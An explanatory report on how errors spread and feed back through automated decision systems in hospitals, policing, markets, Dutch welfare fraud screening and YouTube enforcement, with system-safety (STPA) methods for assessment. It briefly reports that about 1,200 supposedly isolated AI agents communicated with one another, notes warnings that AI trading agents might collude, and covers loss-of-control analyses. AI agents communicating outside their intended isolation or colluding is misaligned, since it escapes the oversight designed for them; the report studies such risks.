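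Suppose 100 patients on a ward would deteriorate without an alert, and the model flags 70 of them. If alerts prevent deterioration in 10% of those 70, the hospital records seven patients who had the signs of danger but no bad outcome. If alerts prevent it in 50%, the hospital records 35, so a more effective warning system adds more misleading examples to its own training data.

Before retraining, Colacci and colleagues also tried removing from the data every patient who had received an alert but had no bad outcome. They concluded that this may help reduce contamination. The remedy that worked best in the earlier simulations by Adam and co-authors instead removed all flagged patients, including those who died.

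Removing only patients with good outcomes also removes genuine false alarms. Suppose the model in the example also flagged 180 patients who were never in danger. The hospital would discard these 180 along with the seven whom the alerts had saved. Every flagged patient left in the data would have had a bad outcome, so a retrained model might exaggerate the risk for similar patients and raise more false alarms. AUC might not reveal this problem because it measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk. Colacci and colleagues presented the work as a poster, which gives little detail on how they decided whether an alert had prevented harm.

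### Deciding whether to retrain

Never retraining a model avoids contamination, but its performance can decline over time. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, a fixed model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, or about one percentage point a year. The AUC of a version retrained every week fell only from 0.851 to 0.838. If a hospital retrained CHARTwatch annually and gained a similar amount each year, a contamination loss close to 2% each time could cancel out the gain, while a much smaller loss would leave retraining worthwhile.

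This is only a rough comparison, because the models predict different outcomes at different hospitals. A hospital also cannot estimate the total loss from weekly updates by multiplying the loss at each retraining by 52, because each weekly update adds fewer altered records than an annual one does.

Hospitals also need to know why a model's measured accuracy has fallen. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated clinicians who treated more patients after an alert and prevented some bad outcomes. When they treated most flagged patients successfully, measured AUC fell sharply, although the model was as good as before at predicting what would happen without treatment. A hospital that saw this drop might replace the model even though its alerts were helping patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* likewise finds that a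 decline in a model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients can be a sign that using the model helps them.

Accuracy can also fall for unrelated reasons. ACP Internist reports that changes during the first wave of COVID-19 altered the pattern of sepsis alerts and led one hospital to switch them off temporarily. A hospital cannot tell from a falling AUC alone whether its patients have changed, its model has deteriorated or its alerts are working.

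The training data may be contaminated even before a hospital adopts machine learning. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used data from King's College Hospital in London to show how an existing warning system can distort tests of a new model. If the new model flags a patient whom the old system helped to save, the test can count the warning as a false alarm.

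Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would provide data unaffected by the alerts, but this is hard to justify if the alerts save lives. A hospital could instead introduce a new system one ward at a time, and run the model on the wards still waiting for it without showing staff the alerts. The new system would not influence those wards' records, though any older warning system still would.

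### Why measured effects look smaller than modelled ones

Input data probably explain much of the difference among the policing studies. The Los Angeles and Pittsburgh trials forecast crimes that the public usually reports, so they tested systems with a low loop gain. None of these trials tested forecasts based on drug crimes that police discover, as Lum and Isaac's simulation did. Chicago's list did use arrests, which are system-generated data, and arrests there increased by a large amount. But the list also targeted named people, so the type of data may not be the only reason.

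Patrols also reduced crime in some of these studies, whereas the urn model assumes that patrols do not affect crime rates. The falls in Pittsburgh and in Jabri's study are direct evidence against that assumption for crimes that victims report. They do not show that more patrols would reduce recorded drug or traffic offences, and Jabri's estimate for traffic suggests that more patrols increase recorded offences.

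The trials were small as well as short. Pittsburgh's hot spots covered only 0.5% of the city at a time, and the programme prevented 24 crimes, equivalent to 1.6% of the city's serious violent crime. Even a successful programme on that scale would barely change the citywide records used for the next forecast. In the simulations, police forces sent all their patrols to the forecast areas, sometimes for hundreds of days. A city that used a system everywhere for ten years would be closer to those simulations than to the trials.

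Weak compliance explains the results less consistently. Officers in Pittsburgh spent an average of 35.5 minutes a day in each hot spot instead of the planned 45, a shortfall too small to hide a strong feedback effect. Compliance was poorer in Philadelphia. In Chicago, officers received "no practical direction" on using the list, according to BBC News. Fortune (2016) recounts that Hollywood told a reporter that implementation was more to blame than the idea of forecasting. Arrests still rose, so poor implementation may remove a programme's intended benefit without removing its harm.

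Compliance matters more at the Toronto hospital, where clinicians disagreed with about a third of the alerts. The worst-case simulations assumed they would accept them all. *From compute to care* reports that CHARTwatch was running 99.6% of the time over 584 days. If staff come to trust the system more and act on more of its alerts, it may save more patients but also contaminate more of the records. A low estimate from the first 100 alerts would then be out of date, and the hospital would need to measure the effect again before retraining.

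## Case reports from markets, welfare agencies and online platforms

Field trials measure average effects over months, so they can easily miss a failure that happens once every several years. Case reports start from such failures and can show what ended them and which effects nobody repaired.

### How a selling program helped to crash a market

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what became known as the Flash Crash. The selling program at its centre followed a simple fixed rule, so the crash is a precedent for AI trading rather than an example of it. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash jointly, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises their report in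 detail.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt that day. The trouble began with the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m., the value of waiting orders to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned.

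The group used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. The sale took about 20 minutes. The group could have had a person control the sale or used a program that took account of the price. During the previous year, it had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of another large order, using manual trading and programs based on price, time and volume.

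The 9% rule created a feedback loop because the program's own sales added to the volume that set its pace. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade rapidly and rarely build up large holdings, probably bought many of the first contracts. They soon began reselling them, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume without bringing in a buyer who wanted to keep the contract, so the program sold faster.

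If each contract the program sold changed hands only once, the program would sell another 0.09 contracts for each one sold a minute earlier, a loop gain of 0.09. If traders passed each contract on four more times within the minute, the gain would be 0.45, and the program would sell almost twice as fast as it would without the loop. The gain would reach 1, the threshold for runaway selling, only if each contract changed hands about 11 times a minute. The loop could therefore speed up the selling considerably without reaching that threshold, but buyers were disappearing at the same time.

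| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have accumulated, and the E-Mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts among themselves and with others, but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading in E-Minis for five seconds |
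| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The program stops selling |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

The pause came from software that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-Minis trade, had installed to prevent a cascade of falling prices. By then, waiting buy orders were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The pause lasted five seconds, which gave buyers enough time to return.

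The program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it must have sold roughly 40,000 in the six minutes afterwards. Prices rose during those six minutes, even though the program was selling at more than twice its earlier average speed. Heavy selling did the most damage when there were few buyers.

### How the fall reached individual shares

As E-Minis fell, traders who profit from small price differences between markets bought them and sold the matching shares or index funds, which carried the fall into the stock market. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused automatically after a sharp price move. Their staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges might later cancel their trades, and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some firms offered worse prices, and a significant number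 withdrew from the market.

These pauses had the opposite effect from the exchange's, which stopped everyone at once so that nobody could sell E-Minis while buyers were absent. The firms stopped separately while orders to sell shares kept arriving, many from ordinary customers who had asked their brokers to sell automatically if a share fell to a certain price. For some of these orders, the only quotes available were stub quotes, which are token offers far from any realistic price. Firms posted them because they had to quote a price at all times. Some trades went through at a penny a share, and others at $100,000.

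After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel all trades at prices at least 60% above or below the 2:40 p.m. price. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. If a share had traded at $40 at 2:40 p.m., a customer who then sold it for $15 would get it back, but one who sold it for $20 would not, because that price was only 50% lower.

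In June 2010, the SEC approved five-minute pauses for individual shares whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011) agreed that the five-second pause in E-Minis had worked, but doubted that five seconds would be enough in a crash driven by real news, when buyers might need longer to return.

### What the first investigation missed

The Flash Crash is unusually well documented because investigators had the exchange's complete order records and interviewed many trading firms, but they overlooked a trader who was spoofing, or placing orders while intending to cancel them. James Moser, who oversaw the CFTC's report as the agency's acting chief economist, later told Treasury & Risk (2015) that his team had not looked for spoofing.

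In 2016, Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, admitted spoofing on the day of the crash (CFTC, *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay*, 2016). One of his programs ran for nearly four and a half hours that day, and its orders made up 20% to 29% of all waiting orders to sell E-Minis. The court found that these orders had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers. They may have weakened the market, but Sarao cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, a minute before the steepest part of the fall began.

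Researchers also revised the account of high-frequency traders' role. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared E-Mini transactions on 6 May with those on the previous three days and found that these traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. The joint report had likewise described their rapid trading with small holdings as typical. If they traded as usual on 6 May while the market around them changed, testing their programs on an ordinary day would have shown nothing unusual.

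Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, had already concluded when the joint report came out that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010, *Crash Cart*). The evidence about Sarao strengthens this view. It is hard to say how far the market would have fallen without the fund's program or without the false orders, because the events of 6 May happened only once.

### Warnings about AI trading

Financial authorities now worry that AI could produce similar crashes. In April 2025, the Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. By March 2026, its Financial Policy Committee thought the risks of AI in finance were likely to increase, perhaps rapidly. The committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets, according to the *Record of the Financial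 Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*.

A committee of British MPs accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI risks. The Bank disagreed, saying that it was running simulations and that its tests would focus on herding that could make sell-offs worse (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In June, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden warned that agents trained in similar ways on similar data could "amplify volatility in stress" (The Next Web, 2026). Days later, Computer Weekly published *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

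In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI trading agents might also collude and might threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). In its latest assessment, the committee considers what could happen when agents at different institutions interact or respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

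These warnings are about what might happen, and none of them cites a crash that AI agents caused. The Flash Crash is an imperfect guide because the fund's program and the high-frequency traders followed different rules, whereas the Bank is mainly concerned about agents that behave alike. The closest precedent is the stock market's second crisis, when many firms' separate programs paused in response to the same falling prices. The music experiment by Hashemi and colleagues makes herding among AI agents plausible, but its agents had no money at stake and no falling price that might lead some of them to buy.

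### Dutch parents accused of fraud

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. Over many years, it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that many could not afford. Officials and the rules they applied caused much of the harm, though people often describe the scandal as the failure of an algorithm.

From 2013, the authority's benefits department used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. For part of that time, the model's indicators included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, so nationality could affect which applications staff checked. The model was not used to decide whether a parent had broken the rules or how much to demand back.

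The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the department's use of nationality and reported in July 2020. Written questions from the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house of parliament, refer to three breaches of privacy law. Only one concerned the model. The other two were that the department had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities without needing them, and that its officials had used nationality in their own searches for organised fraud.

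One of the best-known chains of wrong decisions began when Dutch officials suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of helping parents to cheat. In 2014 they stopped childcare allowance payments to the agency's clients as a group, without first establishing what each family had done. The National Ombudsman counted 232 affected families in a 2017 report on the case, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, a daycare centre in Almere later complained that half its parents had lost the allowance, almost all of them of foreign origin.

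Software that spreads suspicion scores through linked records usually reduces the suspicion at each link. The officials passed it on without reducing it. If ten of a childminding agency's 200 client families had cheated, stopping payments to all 200 would be wrong in 190 cases, even though the suspicion about the agency was correct.

The repayment rules greatly increased the amount that accused parents had to repay. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. For years, the department could demand back a whole year's allowance from a parent who could not prove they had paid their full share, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not account for €200 might therefore have to repay all of it. A more accurate risk model could have spared some parents a check, but it would not have reduced the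 amount demanded from those who failed one.

The tax authority also kept a fraud list, known by its Dutch initials FSV, that included unproven suspicions. It did not tell people they were on the list, and entries reached other public bodies, much as the false finding about Anna reached the housing office.

### What ended the Dutch case

No automatic safeguard stopped these decisions. Parents, lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament spent years uncovering the facts. The administrative court changed its reading of the law in October 2019, and the tax authority shut down the fraud list early in 2020. That December, the parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") criticized the tax authority, the government, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

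The state offered the families compensation, but this could not undo their years of debt. More than a year after its report, the data protection authority also fined the tax authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). Nextens puts the fine at €2.75 million. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) confirms that the responsible minister had accepted the regulator's conclusions. The fine punished the misuse of nationality but did not correct any family's records at the other bodies that had received them.

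Official documents and testimony strongly support this account of what officials did, but even official investigators had trouble getting the facts. According to Nextens, Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the data protection authority, said that the tax authority had misled his agency several times.

The evidence about the model's effects is weaker. The data protection authority examined whether using nationality was lawful, not how many honest parents the model singled out. A feedback loop is plausible, since a self-learning model that sends more foreign parents for checks may later learn from the mistakes those checks find. To measure the loop's gain, researchers would need the model's successive versions and a group of applications that staff had chosen at random for checking.

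### YouTube channels closed because of a link

In early November 2025, YouTube closed the channel of Enderman, who made videos about Windows and had more than 350,000 subscribers. YouTube can close a channel that receives three copyright strikes, which are formal penalties for using other people's material. It can also close channels it considers linked to that one.

YouTube first removed Enderman's second channel, Andrew, according to SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned, And Fans Are Pointing Fingers*. In its email, YouTube attributed this to a connection with another channel, which it had closed over copyright strikes. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the other channel was Japanese and that Enderman denied any association with it. YouTube then removed the main channel. Sportskeeda's *Why was Enderman’s YouTube channel removed?* mentions other affected creators whom YouTube had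 connected to the same Japanese channel.

The copyright strikes may have been entirely justified. If Enderman's account is right, the mistake was in the link, so reviewing the strikes more carefully would not have prevented it. Newman's phone data illustrated the same danger of false links, but the penalty here is much heavier. If a rule closes every linked channel, a distant link brings the same penalty as a close one. A creator with five connected channels could lose all five because of one false link to a stranger.

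Enderman announced the closure and appealed it the same day, but YouTube rejected the appeal, citing the link again, according to Sportskeeda's *YouTube falsely terminating creators' channels controversy*. Other creators said YouTube rejected their appeals within minutes. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* reports that YouTube reinstated some channels after their owners' posts spread widely on X. YouTube later restored Enderman's channel, and PiunikaWeb reports that a couple of other users with the same problem recovered theirs.

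Public attention may have succeeded here after the ordinary appeal failed. A creator with 50 subscribers would find that attention much harder to attract. YouTube gives creators a year to appeal but limits the number of appeals for each closure, according to its help page *Channel or account terminations*. A creator who appeals before finding out what caused a false link may therefore use up a chance to correct it.

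YouTube replied to the complaints on 13 November. According to PPC Land, its staff had reviewed hundreds of social media posts and the channels mentioned in them. The staff upheld the vast majority of the closures, overturned a handful and found no bugs or known issues in YouTube's systems.

This reply is compatible with Enderman's account. Software can work as designed and still apply a rule to a false link, and most people who complain about a closure may have broken the rules. But the review covered people who had complained publicly, so its results may not apply to closures in general.

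The sources for this case are much weaker than those for the other two. Many of the details come from Enderman's own posts and videos, and as SlashGear points out, it is unclear how YouTube decides that two channels are connected. Without YouTube's internal records, outsiders cannot tell whether software made the false link, whether a person approved it, or what evidence it was based on, although several reports blame AI.

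### What case reports can and cannot prove

One well-documented case is enough to prove that errors can spread by a particular path. The Flash Crash showed that trading firms' separate safety pauses could remove buyers from a market when sellers most needed them. In the Dutch case, suspicion of one business stopped payments to hundreds of families, regardless of what each family had done.

Investigations can also uncover connections that a system's design did not include. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A safety test based on the intended layout would have treated each agent as separate.

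A single case is not enough to estimate how often errors spread in the same way. In the year before the Flash Crash, traders made only two single-day E-Mini sales at least as large as the fund group's sale on 6 May, the day of the crash. One crash in three such sales is far too little evidence for a failure rate, especially because the fund group had made one of the earlier sales using a different method and the market was unusually strained on 6 May.

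YouTube has enough cases to calculate how often it closes channels by mistake, but it has not published that rate. According to Creator Handbook, it reported 12 million channel closures in 2025 without giving the number it later overturned. An error rate of one in 10,000 would mean 1,200 mistaken closures, while one in 100 would mean 120,000. Both figures are consistent with YouTube's statement that the vast majority of closures were correct.

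Independent reviewers could estimate the error rate by examining 1,000 closures chosen at random. Counting successful appeals would not be enough, because some people never appeal and YouTube may reject valid appeals. If the reviewers found ten mistakes, the true error rate would probably lie between about 0.5% and 1.8%, or roughly 60,000 to 220,000 of the year's closures. To estimate the reproduction number as well, they would need to know which closures were based only on a link to another channel, and how many further closures each of those had caused.

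## Assessing the safety of a whole decision system

Suppose two welfare agencies buy the same fraud-screening model. Each has 99,000 honest claimants. In tests on settled claims, the model wrongly flags 1% of honest people, which would be 990 at each agency. At the first agency, each wrong flag directly causes an average of 0.4 more wrong flags through shared addresses and bank accounts (a reproduction number of 0.4). The second agency's software gives these links more weight, so its reproduction number is 0.8. At both agencies, 30% of the model's mistakes return as new mistakes each time staff retrain it (a loop gain of 0.3).

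| Wrong flags | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the model test | 990 | 990 |
| After spreading through links | 1,650 | 4,950 |
| After all later rounds of retraining | 2,360 | 7,070 |

The second agency ends up wrongly flagging three times as many people as the first. The model test gives both agencies the same result because it scores claims one at a time, before any flag has spread or entered the training data.

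The table follows one batch of claims until its effects die out. It assumes that the rates stay constant, that each wrong flag reaches someone new, that nobody appeals and that only the model's own mistakes return through retraining. If the flags that spread through links also enter the training data, the first agency's total rises to 3,300. At the second agency, each mistake then leads to five wrong flags, which together lead to 1.5 new mistakes in the next round. The error grows until the agency runs out of people to flag or someone intervenes. Staff who measured the reproduction number and the loop gain separately could find both safely below 1 and miss this growth.

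These rates are invented. If both were close to zero, the total would be barely above 990 and the model test would be nearly enough. But an agency can't know whether its own rates are that low until it has examined its links and its retraining.

### Leveson's theory of accidents

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a property of a whole system. Accidents can happen even when every part works as intended. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of car ferries in Washington State. A rental company's cars had an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the device, and ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

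Older methods of safety analysis divide a system into components, estimate how often each one fails and combine the estimates. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works only if components behave the same way alone as together and no feedback loops or other indirect interactions connect them. The second agency's fraud screen meets neither condition.

Separate reviews can miss the same danger. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely by US Defense Department staff, describes a robot that passes two inspections. Security testers look for familiar software flaws, and a safety board checks the mechanical parts. Neither group notices that someone could make the robot move dangerously by feeding its sensors misleading images.

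Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. A controller (a person, program or organisation) acts on a process and receives feedback about the results. It chooses its actions based on its beliefs about the process, called its process model, and accidents often happen when those beliefs are wrong. For example, a caseworker who sees Ben's risk score of 75 may believe it is based only on Ben's own claim, when 15 of the points come from the false record about Anna.

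### STPA applied to the fraud screen

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns this theory into a four-step search for hazards. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as an honest claimant losing a home. They then identify hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The agency can't control whether a claimant has savings or a patient landlord, but it controls its own payments, so a suitable hazard is "the agency withholds money from an eligible claimant".

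Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component in a hazard. "The model produces a false positive" is only one possible cause, and starting there could lead analysts to overlook others, such as a clerk's typing error. If the hazard is that the agency stops paying eligible claimants, the safety constraint is that it must keep paying them. A further constraint is that if the agency wrongly stops a payment, it must notice and restore the money before the claimant's rent is due.

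The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who can act on whom and what feedback they receive. Managers set the threshold, the model scores claims, caseworkers decide on suspensions and the payments office carries them out. Investigators' findings and appeal results provide feedback. The drawing might show that appeal results reach the payments office but not the team that retrains the model.

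Next, analysts look for unsafe control actions. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists four kinds of control error, all of which could occur at the agency.

| Control error | Example |
|---|---|
| A harmful action | The agency suspends Ben's payments because of the finding about Anna |
| A missing action | Nobody reviews Ben's case after Anna wins her appeal |
| Wrong timing | The suspension takes effect before a caseworker reads the file |
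| Wrong duration | Payments stay suspended after an investigator clears Ben |

In the last step, analysts work out how each error could happen and how a correct action could fail to take effect. Ben's caseworker might not see that the extra points came from Anna's file. Anna's successful appeal might not help Ben because the software stores his score and never recalculates it. Analysts use these scenarios to write requirements. Here, the software must show whose records raised a score and recalculate the score when those records change. Beginners can get stuck at this step, so *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for writing scenarios and finding gaps.

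STPA would find the route from Anna to Ben at both agencies, but it would not show that errors spread twice as readily at the second. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA's steps to reinforcement learning systems, describes STPA as a worst-case method. An agency can use STPA to identify which routes to measure.

### What recent applications to AI have found

Dobbe applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI, beginning with the claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The two agencies show why it isn't sufficient. It may not be necessary either, because a model with many false positives might do little harm if an agency used its flags only to offer people help with their forms.

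Dobbe also uses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example. The system affected families' lives, but it relied on illegitimate inputs, took no account of the consequences for families and had no safeguards against them. Dobbe gives AI a more central role in the harm than the evidence about the Dutch risk model supports. The method fits the case better, because an analysis that began with the hazard of families having to repay money they were entitled to would have pointed to the harsh repayment rules as well as the model.

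*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, tested how much a public register reveals about a municipal algorithm. Eight participants from a municipality, civil society groups and ombudsman offices mapped the system around the algorithm. The resulting system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) identified hazards that the register did not show, including denial of benefits, declining performance and people's inability to contest wrong decisions. However, it is easy to find more hazards than a register shows, and eight people with this experience might have named the same ones without STPA.

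Other researchers have applied the method to the risk of people losing control of AI, as in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied an imaginary AI company whose coding agents can change the company's own software. They combined STPA with two related methods and based their model of the company on regulation, research and developers' published safety policies.

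The published plans described technical barriers in detail but often left out who was responsible for using them. They named no person or body in charge of four important tasks, including pausing or restricting an agent. They named one controller who could expand an agent's use, but nobody who could reduce it. A test of the model would not reveal either gap. Carlucci and colleagues stress that their findings concern the public record, not any company's actual practice, because companies may have filled these gaps internally without saying so.

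### Disputed boundaries

Analysts have to decide where a system ends. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same documents. The decision is also partly political, as *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* acknowledges. A welfare agency that draws the boundary around its own offices can leave out Anna's lost place on the housing list, even though the agency's file caused the loss.

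Leveson and Thomas suggest including within the system boundary whatever the system's designers can at least partly control. The agency doesn't run the housing office, but it decides whether to send a file there and whether to send a correction afterwards, so both decisions belong inside the boundary. This rule won't settle every dispute, because an organisation can arrange to control very little, for example by buying its model from a company that keeps the details secret. A regulator with power over both organisations could draw a wider boundary.

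Disagreement between analysts about where to draw the system's boundary is a reason to publish the chosen boundary and the assumptions behind it. It does little to justify testing only the model, because that also sets a boundary, which excludes most of the routes by which errors spread.

### Cost and the lack of an agreed measure

Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. But they developed STPA, so independent comparisons would be more persuasive.

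Google's accounts of its own success offer some support from commercial software. Its reliability engineers explain in an article published by USENIX, a computing association, that they have adopted Leveson's framework because their systems are growing more complex. Klein (2025) reports in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* that the method prevented major incidents and, in one case, saved months of rework. According to Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the company is also adapting the method to make it more practical and efficient, which suggests that the full version was too demanding for everyday use.

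Most of the promised savings come from finding flaws early. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) makes the same argument for industrial safety, where changing a finished design is expensive. A welfare agency that buys finished software has missed that chance, but it could still start with a rough map and study in detail only the routes that could stop someone's income.

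Expressing the result of an assessment is a harder problem. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that AI has no agreed definition of failure and that organisations rarely record how much they use a system, so incident counts can't be turned into rates. Multiplying the reliabilities of separate components can also give a misleading figure for the whole system, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same errors.

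An agency doesn't need a measure that suits every AI system, though. It could count wrong flags per 1,000 honest claimants, including those from links and retraining. The model test gives 10 at both agencies, while the full count gives 24 at the first and 71 at the second. The agency would still have to decide how to weigh a payment that arrives a day late against the loss of a home.

### Why model tests remain necessary

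Every total in the fraud example starts with the model's 990 mistakes, so a more accurate model would help at both agencies. Whether improving the model is the best use of money depends on how easily errors spread.

| Improvement | Wrong flags, first agency | Wrong flags, second agency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,360 | 7,070 |
| Halve the model's false positive rate | 1,180 | 3,540 |
| Halve the reproduction number | 1,770 | 2,360 |
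| Halve the loop gain | 1,940 | 5,820 |

The first agency should improve its model, and the second should weaken its links. Under these assumptions, halving the reproduction number is the better choice when that number exceeds two-thirds. Both agencies would need a model test to make this comparison.

Pan and colleagues argue that established reliability methods, including those that list how each component can fail, still provide a usable foundation for AI. Carlucci and colleagues likewise describe system analysis as a complement to model tests. The example supports this weaker claim, that model tests are necessary but can be badly incomplete, and does not justify an agency skipping them.

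### Finding the real connections

An official diagram shows the connections that designers intended, which may differ from those that exist. In 2026, for instance, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages. An agency can check its diagram against access logs and exported files, and ask other offices what they receive and how they use it. This could reveal the "undeclared consumers" that Google's engineers warned about.

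The map also goes out of date. Carlucci and colleagues found that small variations in everyday work could gradually weaken safeguards without any single failure. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or procedure changes, because earlier evidence may no longer apply. Kapusta and colleagues make approval of a system depend on continued checks.

### Random samples and planted errors

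The agency can get data from outside the feedback loop by investigating randomly chosen claims. Suppose it investigates 2,000, using investigators who can't see the model's scores. About 1,980 would be honest, and the model would have flagged about 20 of those, which would put its false positive rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.6%. But nearly 2,000 honest people would be investigated, so the agency would need to keep the checks light without making them too weak to find fraud.

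Random assignment can also measure the reproduction number. The agency could divide its claimants into two random halves, keeping linked households together, and stop flags from affecting linked people in one half. Suppose careful checks later find 500 people with original mistakes in each half. If the software wrongly flagged 450 of their direct contacts in the half with active links and 50 in the half with blocked links, the links caused 400 extra wrong flags, and the reproduction number is 400/500, or 0.8.

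To estimate the loop gain, the agency could train one version of the model on all its records and another only on the randomly chosen claims, then compare their errors over several rounds. The second version would have far less data, so the agency would need to separate the effect of feedback from that of a smaller dataset. It could do this by training a third version on an equally small sample of the ordinary records.

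Planting errors in a copy of a decision system can show how errors spread without putting anyone's income at risk. Pan and colleagues list this method, called error injection, but do not test it. The best evidence that it works comes from the experiments on teams of AI agents, in which researchers followed false claims from message to message. A welfare agency could add invented claimants to the copy, give one of them a false fraud finding and count how many linked scores change. It should then withdraw the finding and count how many scores fail to change back. The copy may lack the live system's connections to other offices, so the test could miss some of the routes by which errors spread.

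### Monitoring a model whose alerts change outcomes

Ordinary accuracy figures become misleading once doctors act on a model's alerts. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, studied how a hospital could still detect that such a model is getting worse. Their model predicts outcomes under standard care. Because many high-risk patients receive extra treatment, the predictions can be checked only against the remaining patients, most of whom had low scores. The overall error rate among these patients is a poor guide to how the model performs for patients in general.

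Feng and colleagues therefore compare patients with the same predicted risk. Among patients with a score of 30% who received only standard care, for example, the hospital checks whether the share who fall ill changes over time. This works under either of two conditions:

- Among patients with the same score, doctors' decisions about extra treatment are unrelated to who would have fallen ill without it.
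- Doctors do pick out the sicker patients, but the resulting gap between patients on standard care and all patients with that score stays constant.

Suppose patients with a score of 30% who are on standard care normally fall ill 20% of the time, because doctors have already treated the sicker ones. If that rate rises to 28% and the second condition holds, the risk for everyone with that score has risen by 8 percentage points.

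The method adds up deviations from the expected pattern and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. In the main simulations, alarms came later when clinicians trusted the model more. These clinicians treated nearly every high-risk patient, which left few on standard care from whom the hospital could learn. A rival method, which gave extra weight to those few patients, never detected the decline when trust was highest.

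The team also used 2,434 surgery records from the University of California, San Francisco, to simulate monitoring a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. They trained it on data up to May 2019 and began monitoring in mid-December. The alarm came in late 2020, after the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs and the pandemic had changed who had surgery. The method couldn't identify which change was responsible. A version that the team kept retraining set off no alarm, and its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, still not far above guessing.

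This test shows the method can run on real records. It is weaker evidence that the alarms are right, because the team assumed the first condition held and accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm. In an earlier version of the work, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) also say that a hospital must keep the data for updating a model separate from the data for monitoring it.

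A welfare agency could track how often claims with a given high score turn out to be fraudulent, but for low scores it would need to investigate claims at random. If investigators search harder when they see a high score, their findings also depend partly on the model.

### Stopping and reversing decisions

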